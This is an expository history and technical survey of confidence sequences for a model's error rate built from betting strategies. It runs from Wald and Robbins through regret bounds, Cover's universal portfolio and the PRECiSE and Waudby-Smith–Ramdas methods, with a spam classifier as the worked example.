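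For right-or-wrong losses, the likelihood ratio in Wald's test is also the wealth of a gambler who bets a fixed fraction β. An error multiplies the likelihood ratio of a coin with mean p to a coin with mean m by p/m, and a correct answer multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). These are the gambler's multipliers when β = (p − m)/(m(1 − m)). Betting β = −0.3 against m = 0.12 is therefore the same as running Wald's test of m = 0.12 against p of about 0.088.

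Darling and Robbins defined confidence sequences in 1967 and built them from martingales of the form

Z_n(θ) = exp(θS_n − nψ(θ)),

where S_n is the sum of the first n observations and ψ(θ) is the logarithm of the expectation of e^{θX}. They took each θ as suited to one range of sample sizes. So they cut time into successive blocks, gave block i its own θ_i and its own threshold c_i, and used the martingale inequality to limit the chance of a crossing within block i to 1/c_i. Adding up over the blocks gave a boundary for S_n that grows like σ√(2n ln ln n), the rate in the law of the iterated logarithm. This is still a union bound, but over blocks of sample sizes, with the martingale taking care of the overlap inside each block.

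In 1968, Robbins and Siegmund found a simpler method, which averages Z_n(θ) over a probability distribution of θ instead of switching θ from block to block. The average is again a martingale starting at 1, so one application of the inequality covers all sample sizes, and a suitable distribution gives the same iterated-logarithm rate. *Statistical Methods Related to the Law of the Iterated Logarithm* (Robbins, 1970) collects this work.

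Lai wrote his thesis, *Confidence Sequences and Martingales*, on the subject. In 1976 he proved that the intervals from a mixture eventually shrink to the true parameter if the mixing distribution gives some weight to every open interval of possible values. The ten-pot gambler doesn't meet that condition, so the limit stayed at 0.091.

In papers of 1972 and 1974, Robbins and Siegmund also tried an alternative to mixtures. They used Wald's ratio, but at each step they replaced the fixed alternative with an estimate of the parameter. The ratio is still a martingale because each estimate uses only earlier observations. In gambling terms, the player keeps all the money in one pot and revises the fraction of it to bet before each round.

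Their wider aim was a test that stops only when the evidence against a hypothesis is strong enough, and otherwise runs indefinitely. The statistician Jerzy Neyman called the theory "a remarkable achievement", though Lai concedes that limits on time and money made open-ended tests infeasible. Confidence sequences did find a use in monitoring clinical trials, which Jennison and Turnbull and, independently, Lai proposed in 1984. But the constructions described so far assume that the data come from a family of distributions known up to a parameter, such as coin flips or normal variables, and partial-credit losses do not.

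### Gambling and testing, 1974 to 2018

In 1974 two papers stated explicitly that a bet against a hypothesis is a test of it. One was by Robbins and Siegmund. Orabona and Jun noticed that a betting strategy in one section of that paper appears to be the one that information theorists credit to Krichevsky and Trofimov, who published it seven years later. The other was by Thomas Cover, an information theorist at Stanford, who worked out the best way to bet against a hypothesis about a finite sequence of outcomes. Cover's paper remained a technical report. Judging from a footnote on its first page, he had submitted it to the *Annals of Statistics*, and Orabona and Jun suspect that the journal rejected it.

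After that the two fields developed separately. Information theorists knew that a good gambler, a good predictor and a good compression program are mathematically much the same thing, and they tested random-number generators by trying to compress the output. According to Orabona and Jun, statisticians dropped the gambling view for about thirty years. Statisticians kept using martingales, which arguably preserved the idea, but Orabona and Jun reply that work on martingales leaves out much that a gambler cares about, such as whether anyone can compute the bets in practice and how well they do when the outcomes follow no probability law.

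Shafer and Vladimir Vovk revived the gambling approach in a 2001 book that rebuilt probability theory on betting games, with Ville's strategies as the basic objects. In 2011, they and colleagues proposed non-negative martingales as a general tool for testing. These works rarely included strategies that one could program. In 2007, Vovk gave the first explicit Hoeffding-type bound in this framework. Nobody in this line of work had written down how to turn an arbitrary betting algorithm into a numerical confidence sequence, although Shafer has told Orabona and Jun that the method follows obviously from the results. Harrie Hendriks published the first implementable version for bounded variables in 2018.

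The theory still offered little guidance on which strategy to choose. As late as 2021, Shafer wrote that no strategy gives the smallest set at every sample size and error level, so any choice is "a balancing act". Two proposals from 2019 addressed this choice. Peter Grünwald and colleagues suggested maximising expected log-wealth, much as Kelly had, for hypotheses about parametric families. The other proposal measured a strategy by its regret and led to a different way of proving confidence sequences.

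### From a regret bound to a confidence sequence

Regret is a rival's log-wealth minus the gambler's, where the rival sees all the losses first and then picks the one fixed fraction that would have made the most money. The ten-pot gambler finished with 59 against m = 0.12, while the best of the ten fractions would have made 277, so the regret against those ten was ln(277/59) = 1.54. That regret can never exceed ln 10 = 2.30, because the gambler ends with at least a tenth of what the best fraction would have made.

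Now suppose that some strategy has a regret of at most R(t) after t bets, for every possible sequence of losses and against every allowed fraction. Then for any m,

ln W_t(m) ≥ max_β Σ_{i≤t} ln(1 + β(X_i − m)) − R(t).

This line is an arithmetic fact about sequences of numbers between 0 and 1. It involves no probability, so it would hold even if an adversary chose the losses.

Probability enters when m is the true mean. The game is then fair, and by Ville's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

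ln W_t(μ) < ln(1/δ) for every t.

Putting the two lines together gives, with the same probability,

max_β Σ_{i≤t} ln(1 + β(X_i − μ)) < ln(1/δ) + R(t) for every t.

To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator computes the left-hand side for each candidate m and keeps every m that satisfies the inequality.

The evaluator can compute the final inequality from the losses, the best fixed bet in hindsight and R(t), without working out the strategy's bets or wealth. Jang, Jun and colleagues (2023), in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting*, stress that it is enough for a betting algorithm with that regret guarantee to exist. This saves computation, because good strategies can be slow to run and playing the game literally would require a separate run for every candidate mean. However, the resulting set is never smaller than the one from running the strategy, and it is larger whenever the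 true regret is below R(t).

The term R(t) is not a technicality that a better proof could remove. It is tempting to apply Ville's inequality directly to the best fixed bet, but the rival chooses the fraction after seeing the losses, so the rival's wealth isn't a martingale. Against the true mean, the rival's log-wealth is roughly

(Σ(X_i − μ))² / (2Σ(X_i − μ)²).

Agrawal and Ramdas explain that, by the law of the iterated logarithm, this quantity keeps returning to about the iterated logarithm of the sum in the denominator. With enough data, it therefore passes ln 20, or any other fixed threshold, even though the candidate is correct. An evaluator who left out R(t) would be certain to discard the true risk eventually.

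### How the result compares with the older bounds

The logarithm is a concave function, so between X = 0 and X = 1 the curve ln(1 + β(X − m)) lies above the straight line joining its end points. Replacing each term by the line and then choosing the best β gives

max_β Σ_{i≤t} ln(1 + β(X_i − m)) ≥ t · kl(μ̂, m) ≥ 2t(μ̂ − m)²,

where μ̂ is the running mean. The first step is an equality for right-or-wrong losses. The second is the inequality that led from the Bernoulli-KL bound to Hoeffding's. Every candidate that survives therefore lies within

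√((ln(1/δ) + R(t))/(2t))

of the running mean. This is Hoeffding's half-width with one change: where the fixed-sample formula has ln(2/δ), which is ln(1/δ) + ln 2, the new one has ln(1/δ) + R(t). The ln 2 paid for looking at both ends of the interval. R(t) pays for both ends and for all sample sizes.

How fast the interval shrinks depends on the betting strategy. If the strategy's regret grows like ln t, the interval shrinks like √(ln t/t), and if the regret grows like ln ln t, the interval shrinks at the best possible rate. For Cover's universal portfolio, a mixture described in the next section, R(t) is 4.03 at the thousandth loss. The spam classifier's interval at that point is 0.057 to 0.124. The union bound with Hoeffding's interval had given 0.087 ± 0.094, which extends below zero and so gives no useful lower bound.

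For partial-credit losses that vary little, the best fixed bet earns far more than t · kl(μ̂, m), and the evaluator can exclude candidates correspondingly closer to the running mean. To see the effect in a formula, use the inequality ln(1 + y) ≥ y − y², which holds for y ≥ −0.68, and consider only fractions between −1/2 and 1/2. Write D for μ̂ − μ and V for the average of (X_i − μ)². The best fixed bet's log-wealth is then at least

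t(βD − β²V)

for each such β. The choice β = D/(2V), which is allowed when |D| ≤ V, turns this into tD²/(4V). Combined with the regret argument, this gives

|D| < 2√(V(ln(1/δ) + R(t))/t).

The width now depends on the spread of the losses, as in an empirical Bernstein bound, without a separate step to estimate the variance. The constant is worse than Bernstein's by a factor of √2, before counting R(t), because the inequality used for the logarithm is crude. Jang and colleagues, who sketch this relaxation, recommend skipping it, because a computer can find the candidates that satisfy the original inequality and the resulting interval is tighter.

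### Where the regret argument came from

Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015) introduced the idea of deriving probability bounds from regret bounds in *On Equivalence of Martingale Tail Bounds and Deterministic Regret Inequalities*, which appeared at a conference in 2017. Their opening example bounds the length of the sum of n random vectors, each of length at most 1 and with expectation zero given the earlier ones.

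The regret argument uses a player who picks a point in the unit ball before seeing each vector, then moves it by a small gradient step. For any sequence of n vectors, the length of the sum exceeds the player's total winnings by at most √n. The winnings are a sum of fair bets with stakes of at most 1, so by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's argument to martingales, the chance that they exceed u is at most exp(−u²/(2n)). The same bound therefore holds for the chance that the sum is longer than √n + u, which reduces the vector problem to a bound on scalar bets.

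Rakhlin and Sridharan also argued in the other direction, deducing from a bound on the expected length of such sums that a player with small regret must exist, without constructing one. Their title uses the word "equivalence" because the argument runs both ways, although each pass from one bound to the other and back can worsen the constants.

The example covers only one sample size, n, because the player's step size is 1/√n and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality is applied at n. In the betting version that Jang and colleagues present, the method applies Markov's inequality to the wealth after a fixed number of bets. Replacing Markov's inequality with Ville's makes the result hold at all sample sizes without changing the arithmetic of the regret bound.

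Francesco Orabona has described how he came to that step. He works on online learning, the study of algorithms that predict one item at a time with no assumptions about the data, and had been designing betting algorithms for it. In November 2016 he heard Rakhlin and Sridharan's work presented at a workshop in Leiden and combined it with his own. This gave a bound that holds at all sample sizes, but with ln t where the law of the iterated logarithm has ln ln t. In April 2017 Wouter Koolen published a blog post with a short proof of that law, and after reading it Orabona found how to improve the rate. He wrote up the proof in a technical report dated 22 January 2018, set it aside for a year, and made it public only in 2026.

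The report, Orabona (2018), in *From Betting to Empirical Bernstein LIL*, concerns outcomes g between −1 and 1 with expectation zero given the past. The gambler's fractions follow a distribution with density proportional to

1/(|β| ln²(|β|/γ)), with γ > 1,

which puts a great deal of money on very small bets. Orabona shows that the mixture's wealth is large whenever the sum of the outcomes is large compared with S_t, the sum of their squares. Ville's inequality, which he calls Doob's, then limits the sum at all t simultaneously to roughly 2√(S_t ln ln S_t) when S_t is large. The bound adapts to the observed spread, hence the "empirical Bernstein" of the title. Strictly speaking the proof bounds the gambler's wealth from below without ever mentioning regret, but the logic is the same: a guarantee that holds for every sequence, followed by one use of the martingale inequality.

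Orabona says he published the report to set the history straight, now that the results have become important in the field. He has a stake in that history, but he reproduces the text unchanged apart from a typo in the title, says several people had copies from 2017 on, and thanks Ashok Cutkosky and Aaditya Ramdas, who pointed out small mistakes in November 2017 and January 2018. Ramdas later co-authored the main rival approach to betting, so the acknowledgement is easy to check.

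The argument first appeared in print in Jun and Orabona (2019), in *Parameter-Free Online Convex Optimization with Sub-Exponential Noise*, where it takes up a short section near the end. The paper is mainly about optimisation with noisy gradients, and the noise has no upper limit, so a single bad outcome could leave a gambler with less than nothing. Jun and Orabona therefore follow a different quantity, a "potential" that is never negative and whose expectation the gambler's expected wealth always matches or exceeds. When the outcomes have mean zero, the potential is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value is at most its present value. The proof of Ville's inequality works for supermartingales too, with "at most 1" in place of "equal to 1". For noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ, the sum of the first t outcomes then stays,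 with probability at least 1 − δ, below

σ√(2t ln((6π√e/δ)^{3/2} · (ln²√t + 1))) for every t.

For large t this grows like 2σ√(t ln ln t), which matches the rate in the law of the iterated logarithm but with a constant √2 times as large.

Jun and Orabona had no particular interest in evaluating models. Handling losses between 0 and 1 still required a betting algorithm with a regret guarantee against the best fixed fraction when outcomes could fall anywhere in a range. The fast algorithms then used in online learning had guarantees only against a weaker benchmark. Cover had published a strategy with the stronger guarantee in 1991, in a paper about the stock market.

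## Two ways to bet: tuned strategies and the universal portfolio, 2018 to 2024

Cover's 1991 strategy divides the money among all fixed betting fractions at the start and never moves it between them. A gambler can instead keep the money together and adjust the fraction after every loss. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas mostly used this second approach in a paper they posted in 2020. Orabona and Jun replied a year later with a method based on Cover's strategy and its regret bound. The final versions of both papers appeared in 2024, and the two pairs of researchers disagree about whether regret bounds can produce narrow intervals.

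### Fractions tuned to the variance

Hendriks's 2018 preprint came before both papers. According to Orabona and Jun, he spread the money evenly over all allowed fractions and found that the resulting test did well in a simple example. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, working independently of him, tried many strategies. For general use, they recommend one that bases the size of each bet on the variance of the losses so far.

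To see why the variance matters, suppose that the losses have variance σ² and that a gambler bets a small fixed fraction β against a candidate m lying a distance D below the risk. After t losses the log-wealth is about t(βD − β²σ²/2). If the gambler has to reach ln(2/δ) to exclude the candidate (the 2 comes from splitting the money in half, as described below), then the bets exclude candidates at a distance of at least

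(ln(2/δ) + tβ²σ²/2)/(tβ).

This distance is smallest at β = √(2 ln(2/δ)/(σ²t)). The bets should therefore be larger when the losses vary less, and they should shrink as the data accumulate.

The gambler knows neither σ² nor the sample size at which the evaluator will stop. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore use

β_t = √(2 ln(2/δ) / (σ̂²_{t−1} · t · ln(t + 1))),

where σ̂²_{t−1} is an estimate from the earlier losses only. It comes from σ̂²_t = (1/4 + Σ_{i≤t}(X_i − μ̂_i)²)/(t + 1) with μ̂_t = (1/2 + Σ_{i≤t}X_i)/(t + 1). The added 1/4 and 1/2 keep the first estimates away from zero. A bad estimate makes the interval wider but can't invalidate it, because the game is fair for any fraction that depends only on the past.

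The factor ln(t + 1) makes the interval shrink faster as t grows. With changing fractions, the distance becomes (ln(2/δ) + σ²Σβ_i²/2)/Σβ_i. If β_i fell like 1/√i, the sum of squares would grow like ln t and the width would fall like ln t/√t. With the factor, the sum of squares grows like ln ln t and the width falls like √(ln t/t) times ln ln t. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat ln ln t as a constant because it is only about 5.2 even when t is the number of atoms in the universe.

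At the thousandth email, the formula gives the spam classifier's gambler a fraction of about 0.12. For the partial-credit losses of Example B, half of them 0.2 and half 0.4, it gives about 0.32.

### Hedging, and a grid of candidates

The formula gives the size of the bet but not its direction, so the gambler bets half the money that the losses will average above m and the other half that they will average below it. A cap c, usually 1/2 or 3/4, limits the share of either half that can be lost on one observed loss. This limits the fraction bet to c/m for the upward bet and c/(1 − m) for the downward bet.

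If m is the true risk, the sum of the two halves is a martingale, so the evaluator could exclude m as soon as the sum reaches 1/δ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas wait until one half alone reaches 1/δ, which means it has grown by a factor of 2/δ, or 40 when δ is 0.05. They call the larger of the two halves the hedged capital process.

Waiting for one half of the money to grow large enough by itself, instead of using the sum of both halves, guarantees that the surviving candidates form an interval. Apart from the cap, the fractions bet are the same for every m. A higher m makes each multiplier on the upward bets smaller, even with the cap, so the upward half has less money at higher values of m. The upward bets therefore exclude every candidate below some point and none above it. The downward bets do the reverse. The survivors also formed an interval in simulations using the sum, but the authors had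 no proof that they always would. The choice barely affects the interval's width, because whenever one half is large, the other is close to worthless.

A program can't run a gambler for each of infinitely many candidates. Because the surviving candidates form an interval, it can run gamblers on a grid, such as 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, and extend the surviving range to the next grid point on each side. It can also search for the two end points directly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas used 1,000 evenly spaced candidates in their timing tests.

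The interval has the drawback of depending on the order of the losses. With c = 1/2 and the 87 errors spread evenly through the 1,000 emails, the spam classifier's upper limit is about 0.12. Moving one error from the end of the test to the first fifty emails raises the limit by about 0.003, because the gambler betting downwards stakes nearly five times as much on an early email as on a late one. If the losses are independent and the sample size is chosen in advance, the evaluator can shuffle the losses many times and average the wealth to reduce this dependence. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas tried this on a related interval and report that it neither helped nor hurt. The averaged interval is valid only at the chosen sample size.

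The same fractions, kept between 0 and 1, also give an interval that needs no grid. Its centre is the weighted mean Σβ_iX_i/Σβ_i, and its half-width is

(ln(2/δ) + Σ(X_i − μ̂_{i−1})²(−ln(1 − β_i) − β_i)) / Σβ_i.

This is an empirical Bernstein bound that holds at all sample sizes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found it about as narrow as an earlier one by Howard and colleagues, and more than 500 times faster to compute. For 1,000 losses that alternate between 0.2 and 0.4 (Example B made ten times longer), it gives 0.288 to 0.312 with the fractions capped at 1/2. Running the hedged bets gives 0.290 to 0.310.

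### More aggressive strategies, and the simulations

The recommended fractions ignore how far m is from the observed mean, although the gambler should bet more against a candidate that is farther off. A strategy called GRAPA ("growth rate adaptive to the particular alternative") does this by finding the fraction that would have earned the most against m on the losses so far, and betting that fraction next. Finding it takes a numerical search for each candidate and each loss. A quick approximation, before capping, is

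β = (μ̂ − m)/(σ̂² + (μ̂ − m)²),

with the mean and variance of the past losses. After 87 errors in 1,000 emails, the approximation gives −0.16 against m = 0.10, where the exact search gives −0.14.

The paper has several other variants. LBOW chooses the fraction that maximises a simple lower bound on the log-wealth. ONS adapts the online Newton step, an algorithm from online learning. A mixture called hgKelly splits the money over a grid of fixed fractions, much as the ten-pot gambler did. ConBo computes its fractions against only two candidates, the current ends of the interval, then uses them against all the others.

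Strategies that choose a separate fraction for each candidate can leave a set with gaps in it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas constructed an example, but say that one has to go looking for such cases. The running times matter more in practice. The table gives the time to process 1,000 flips of a fair coin on a laptop:

| Strategy | Always gives an interval? | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| ConBo with LBOW fractions | yes | 0.08 |
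| Hedged, tuned to the variance | yes | 0.25 |
| hgKelly, 20 fractions each way | yes | 1.38 |
| LBOW | no | 0.25 |
| GRAPA, approximate | no | 0.35 |
| ONS | no | 12.45 |
| GRAPA, exact | no | 197.38 |

To compare widths, they simulated four kinds of data: a fair coin, a coin with mean 0.1, numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and numbers from a Beta(10, 30) distribution, which cluster around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.07. They averaged five random draws of each. The betting methods gave narrower confidence sequences than those of Howard and colleagues and of Kuchibhotla and Zheng on all four. In a separate comparison with their own Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein sequences, the hedged bets did about as well on the fair coin and much better on the Beta(10, 30) data. A fair coin has the largest variance possible, so adapting to the variance helps little there.

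### Are regret bounds too loose?

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtained these results by computing the actual wealth from the bets, without using a regret bound. They explain, in an appendix that Orabona and Jun quote, that algorithms built around regret tend to do worse in practice because regret bounds are "typically loose in their constants", and that the resulting inequalities "are not tight in practice".

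The constants in the regret bound affect the interval's width. The evaluator excludes a candidate when the best fixed bet's log-wealth reaches ln(1/δ) + R(t), where R(t) is the regret bound after t losses. With δ = 0.05, the first term is 3.0, and the universal portfolio's regret bound at the thousandth loss is 4.0. If a looser proof had given 6.0, the interval would be about 13% wider.

Orabona and Jun concede that mathematicians often accept a looser bound to get a simple formula, but a computer can evaluate a complicated bound just as well. They call betting without a regret guarantee "a step back", and they object to the common belief that a bound covering every sequence must be pessimistic on ordinary data. Regret is the log-wealth from betting the best fixed fraction minus the log-wealth of the strategy, so even a strategy with exactly the same regret on every sequence makes more money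 on easy data, where the best fixed fraction also makes more. When losses are drawn independently from one distribution, no strategy has a higher long-run growth rate than the best fixed fraction, which makes it a sensible benchmark.

The two sides may disagree partly because they have different bounds in mind. The older guarantees of online learning use a weaker benchmark than the best fixed betting fraction in the full range, so intervals built on them would probably have been wide. Orabona and Jun wanted a guarantee against the stronger benchmark and found it in investment theory.

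### A bet on a loss as a portfolio of two stocks

Each loss X changes the value of two imaginary stocks, an error stock and a success stock. It multiplies money in the error stock by X/m and money in the success stock by (1 − X)/(1 − m). In the spam classifier example, with m = 0.12, an error multiplies money in the error stock by 8.33 and wipes out money in the success stock. A correct answer wipes out money in the error stock and multiplies money in the success stock by 1.136.

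An investor who puts a share b of the money in the error stock and the rest in the success stock multiplies the total by

b · X/m + (1 − b) · (1 − X)/(1 − m) = 1 + β(X − m), with β = (b − m)/(m(1 − m)).

The two sides agree because both are straight lines in X with the same slope, and both equal 1 at X = m. Portfolios and bets are therefore equivalent. Putting everything in the success stock (b = 0) is the largest downward bet, β = −1/(1 − m), and putting everything in the error stock is the largest upward bet, β = 1/m. At b = m the gains and losses cancel, so the investor isn't betting.

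The earlier bet of −0.3 against m = 0.12 corresponds to b = 0.088, the alternative error rate in Wald's test. When each loss is 0 or 1, choosing a portfolio is always equivalent to choosing such an alternative.

A fixed fraction β corresponds to a fixed share b, which the investor restores before each new loss by moving money between the stocks. In 1991 Cover spread the starting money evenly over all such shares. In 1996 he and Erik Ordentlich analysed a different split, the Dirichlet(1/2, 1/2) distribution, whose density is

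1/(π√(b(1 − b))).

It puts more money near b = 0 and b = 1, where an even spread does badly.

### How far the universal portfolio can fall behind

For right-or-wrong losses, one can work out the regret exactly. After k errors in t examples, the money that started at share b has grown by a factor of

b^k(1 − b)^{t−k} / (m^k(1 − m)^{t−k}).

The denominator is the same for every b, so it cancels when we compare two strategies. The best fixed share is the observed error rate, k/t. For the universal portfolio, we average the numerator over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives

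Γ(k + 1/2) · Γ(t − k + 1/2) / (π · Γ(t + 1)).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions: Γ(t + 1) is t!, and Γ(1/2) is √π. To get the regret, divide the best share's value, (k/t)^k(1 − k/t)^{t−k}, by this average and take the logarithm. The result is largest when the answers are all right or all wrong, and then it equals

R(t) = ln(√π · Γ(t + 1) / Γ(t + 1/2)).

The ratio of gamma functions is close to √t, so R(t) is roughly ½ ln(πt). It is 2.9 after 100 losses, 4.0 after 1,000 and 5.2 after 10,000.

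The same bound covers losses with partial credit. Multiply out the product of all t multipliers, collect the terms with the same power of b, and the wealth at share b becomes a sum

a₀(1 − b)^t + a₁b(1 − b)^{t−1} + … + a_t b^t.

The coefficients are nonnegative and don't depend on b. So the wealth on partial-credit losses is a weighted sum of terms, each with the same form as the wealth on a sequence of right and wrong answers. In each term, the universal portfolio gets at least a fraction e^{−R(t)} of what the best share gets, so it also gets at least that fraction of the best share's total wealth.

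Cover and Ordentlich showed that this split is close to the best possible, with a guaranteed regret at most ln√(2π), or 0.92, above the smallest that any strategy could guarantee. The even spread in Hendriks's preprint can have a regret of up to ln(t + 1), which is 6.9 at the thousandth loss. The difference is largest for models that are almost always right. It is small for the spam classifier, with 87 errors in 1,000, where the Dirichlet split has a regret of 3.7 and the even spread has 3.8.

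### From the regret to an interval

Orabona and Jun turned this into a program called PRECiSE-CO96, short for "Portfolio REgret for Confidence SEquences" plus the initials and year of the 1996 paper. For each candidate m it computes

H(m) = max_β Σ_{i≤t} ln(1 + β(X_i − m)),

and it keeps m if H(m) is below ln(1/δ) plus the regret.

The program can find the ends quickly because H never falls as the candidate m moves away from the running mean. At the running mean, the best fraction and H are both zero. For a candidate above the running mean, the best fraction is negative, since the losses have run lower than m. If we raise m, the range of allowed negative fractions widens, so we can keep the same fraction, and every multiplier 1 + β(X_i − m) goes up. The same argument works in the other direction for candidates below the running mean. Provided that the regret term doesn't depend on m, the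 surviving candidates therefore form a single interval around the running mean. The program can then locate each end by binary search, testing the midpoint of the remaining range and discarding the half that can't contain the end.

The program also uses a sharper regret than the worst case R(t), since the regret is smaller when the best share lies well away from 0 and 1. But the best share varies with m, and Orabona and Jun found numerically that using the sharper value directly can produce a set with gaps. They therefore take the largest regret over all candidates between the running mean and the previous end of the interval, and use that one number throughout the search. For the spam classifier, this lowers the regret from 4.03 to 3.68 and narrows the interval from 0.057–0.124 to 0.058–0.123.

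### What one observation can exclude

With a single loss X₁, no computer is necessary. Take a candidate m below X₁. The best bet in hindsight is the boldest one, β = 1/m, which multiplies the money by X₁/m. The regret bound at t = 1 is ln 2. The candidate is therefore out if

ln(X₁/m) − ln 2 ≥ ln(1/δ), which means m ≤ δX₁/2.

For a candidate above X₁, the best bet is β = −1/(1 − m), with a multiplier of (1 − X₁)/(1 − m), so the candidate is out if 1 − m ≤ δ(1 − X₁)/2. What remains runs from δX₁/2 to 1 − δ(1 − X₁)/2, and its width is

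1 − δ(1 − X₁)/2 − δX₁/2 = 1 − δ/2.

The first interval has the same width whatever the first loss is, and for δ = 0.05 that width is 0.975. Later intervals are never wider, because the program intersects each with the one before.

An interval of width 0.975 is too wide to be useful, but it is only slightly wider than the exact fixed-sample interval for a single coin flip, which has width 1 − δ, or 0.95. Orabona and Jun read the factor of 1/2 as spending half of the error level on the first observation and keeping the other half for all the later ones. They credit the result to using the full range of betting fractions, which a gambler whose bets are capped can't do. After a model has answered its first ten questions correctly, the upper limit on its risk is down to 0.38.

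### The order of the data

The wealth from betting a fixed fraction is a product with one factor per loss, so it doesn't depend on the order of the losses. The universal portfolio's wealth after t losses is an average of such products, so it doesn't depend on the order either. Nor does the best fixed bet's wealth, so an interval based on the worst-case regret R(t) has the same advantage.

Orabona and Jun value this independence from order because it avoids a "lottery" over orderings. With an order-dependent method, an evaluator could reshuffle the graded answers until the interval looked good. Some dependence returns when the program intersects the current interval with all the earlier ones, since those depend on which losses came first. An evaluator can avoid this by skipping the intersection, but the interval will sometimes be slightly wider.

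### A faster version, and one for very long runs

PRECiSE-CO96 goes back over all the past losses whenever a new one arrives, so the work per loss grows with t. Orabona and Jun's faster program, PRECiSE-A-CO96, stores only the running mean and variance. It uses an inequality that Fan, Grama and Liu published in 2015. For β between 0 and 1/m,

ln(1 + β(X − m)) ≥ β(X − m) − (X − m)² · (−ln(1 − βm) − βm)/m²,

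and a mirror image holds for negative fractions. Summed over all the losses, the right-hand side depends only on their mean and variance, and the best β has a simple formula.

The inequality is loose in small samples, so the program also computes t · kl(μ̂, m) and uses the larger number. Combining two separate bounds normally requires splitting δ between them. That isn't necessary here because both numbers are lower bounds on the same wealth, and the guarantee fails only if that wealth gets too large. For the 1,000 losses alternating between 0.2 and 0.4, the fast program gives an interval of 0.287 to 0.315, compared with 0.248 to 0.356 from the divergence alone.

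Both programs have a regret that grows like ½ ln t because they put too little money on small bets. Their intervals therefore shrink like √(ln t/t), which is slower than the iterated-logarithm rate. After t losses, the candidates still in doubt are so close to the running mean that the best fraction to bet against them is of order 1/√t, up to a slowly growing factor. The fractions that do nearly as well lie in a window about 1/√t wide. The Dirichlet split puts about 1/√t of the money in that window, which lowers log-wealth by ½ ln t relative to the best fraction.

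PRECiSE-R70 uses a split adapted from Robbins's 1970 paper, with a density on fractions between −1 and 1 proportional to

1/(|β| · ln(c/|β|) · (ln ln(c/|β|))²), where c = 6.6e.

This density rises so steeply as the bet approaches zero that the same window holds roughly 1/ln t of the money, apart from a smaller factor. The loss in log-wealth therefore falls to about ln ln t. For large t the half-width approaches σ√(2 ln ln t/t), which matches the law of the iterated logarithm, including its constant.

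The Robbins split puts little money on bold bets, so it is a poor choice for small samples. Orabona and Jun suggest giving half of the money to each split. The total is then at least half of what either would have made alone, so the mixture's log-wealth is at most ln 2 below that of the better split.

### The experiment, and the runs it left out

Orabona and Jun tested their programs on the four distributions that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas had used, with δ = 0.05. They compared the programs with three of the betting methods (the hedged one, ConBo with LBOW fractions, and a split over ten bets) and with a sequence by Howard and colleagues that attains the iterated-logarithm rate.

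With few observations, PRECiSE-CO96 gave the narrowest intervals. At intermediate sample sizes, the strategies of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas had what Orabona and Jun call a marginal gain, which seemed to disappear as the sample grew. By 100,000 observations, PRECiSE-R70 gave the narrowest intervals.

They suspect that the advantage fades because the competing programs use a fixed grid. This is plausible for the split over ten bets, which gets stuck in the same way as the ten-pot gambler. The hedged method has a different problem, the extra factor of ln ln t in its width. If the spam classifier still had an observed error rate of 8.7% after 100,000 emails, the tuned bets would put the upper limit about 0.005 above that rate, and the universal portfolio about 0.004.

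Orabona and Jun repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the first five runs in which every interval of every method contained the true mean. They excluded runs with a miss because a sequence that misses the true mean tends to be too narrow, which would make the method that failed look better. This is reasonable for comparing widths, although it favours runs in which the running mean stayed close to the true mean. The selected runs can't show how often any method fails, because all the failures were removed. Even all ten runs would be far too few to check a 5% error level, for which the evidence is the proof.

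Five runs are also few for ranking nearly equal methods, so the marginal gain in the middle range could be partly luck. PRECiSE-CO96's lead at the very start is more certain, because the formula determines the width after one observation.

### Computing the portfolio's wealth exactly

A regret bound is only necessary if the actual wealth is too hard to compute. Ryu and Bhatt (2024), in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies*, describe how to compute it, building on a remark in the 1996 paper. When one multiplies out the wealth as above, the part of each coefficient that depends on the losses is the same for every candidate m. Call it p_t(k). It is the probability of getting k heads from t coins if the i-th coin comes up heads with probability X_i. A new loss updates all of these numbers at once:

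p_t(k) = X_t · p_{t−1}(k − 1) + (1 − X_t) · p_{t−1}(k).

The computation per loss still grows with t, as in PRECiSE-CO96, but the result is the universal portfolio's true wealth. Ryu and Bhatt also prove that the surviving candidates always form an interval. For right-or-wrong losses, the sum reduces to the single formula with gamma functions, and the computation per loss is constant.

The exact wealth helps to settle the dispute about constants. For the 1,000 losses alternating between 0.2 and 0.4, the intervals are:

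| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Hedged bets tuned to the variance | 0.290 to 0.310 |
| Universal portfolio, exact wealth | 0.290 to 0.310 |
| Universal portfolio, regret bound | 0.288 to 0.312 |
| Universal portfolio, mean and variance only | 0.287 to 0.315 |

Near the ends of the interval, the portfolio's true regret on these losses is about 2, half of what the bound allows. So Waudby-Smith and Ramdas have a point about steady partial-credit losses, where the bound makes the interval about a fifth wider than necessary. But the extra width comes from the bound, and the portfolio does as well as their strategy. On right-or-wrong losses, the sharper regret in PRECiSE-CO96 is exact, so the evaluator loses nothing by using it.

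Ryu and Bhatt compared the exact calculation with the PRECiSE programs on six distributions, averaging five runs for each, and the exact calculation gave the narrowest intervals every time. They did not include the strategies of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. They also propose an approximation that takes constant work per loss. It extends the inequality of Fan and colleagues from the mean and variance to higher powers of the losses. With powers up to the sixth, it comes close to the exact portfolio after a few dozen losses, and they suggest using the exact calculation for the first 50. The approximation needs a numerical integral at every step, and in their implementation it was slower than the exact calculation for up to about 100,000 losses.

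## What a guarantee at every sample size costs, 2021 to 2025

The fixed-sample bounds varied widely on two data sets. Example A is a model with 50 errors in 1,000 questions, and Example B is 100 partial-credit losses, half of them 0.2 and half 0.4. The universal portfolio's regret bound gives intervals for the same data that hold at every sample size. Compared with the fixed-sample Bernoulli-KL interval, the new interval is more than a third wider in Example A but only about a third as wide in Example B. The relationship between the best fixed bet and the two older families of bounds helps explain why.

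### The best bet earns at least the KL divergence

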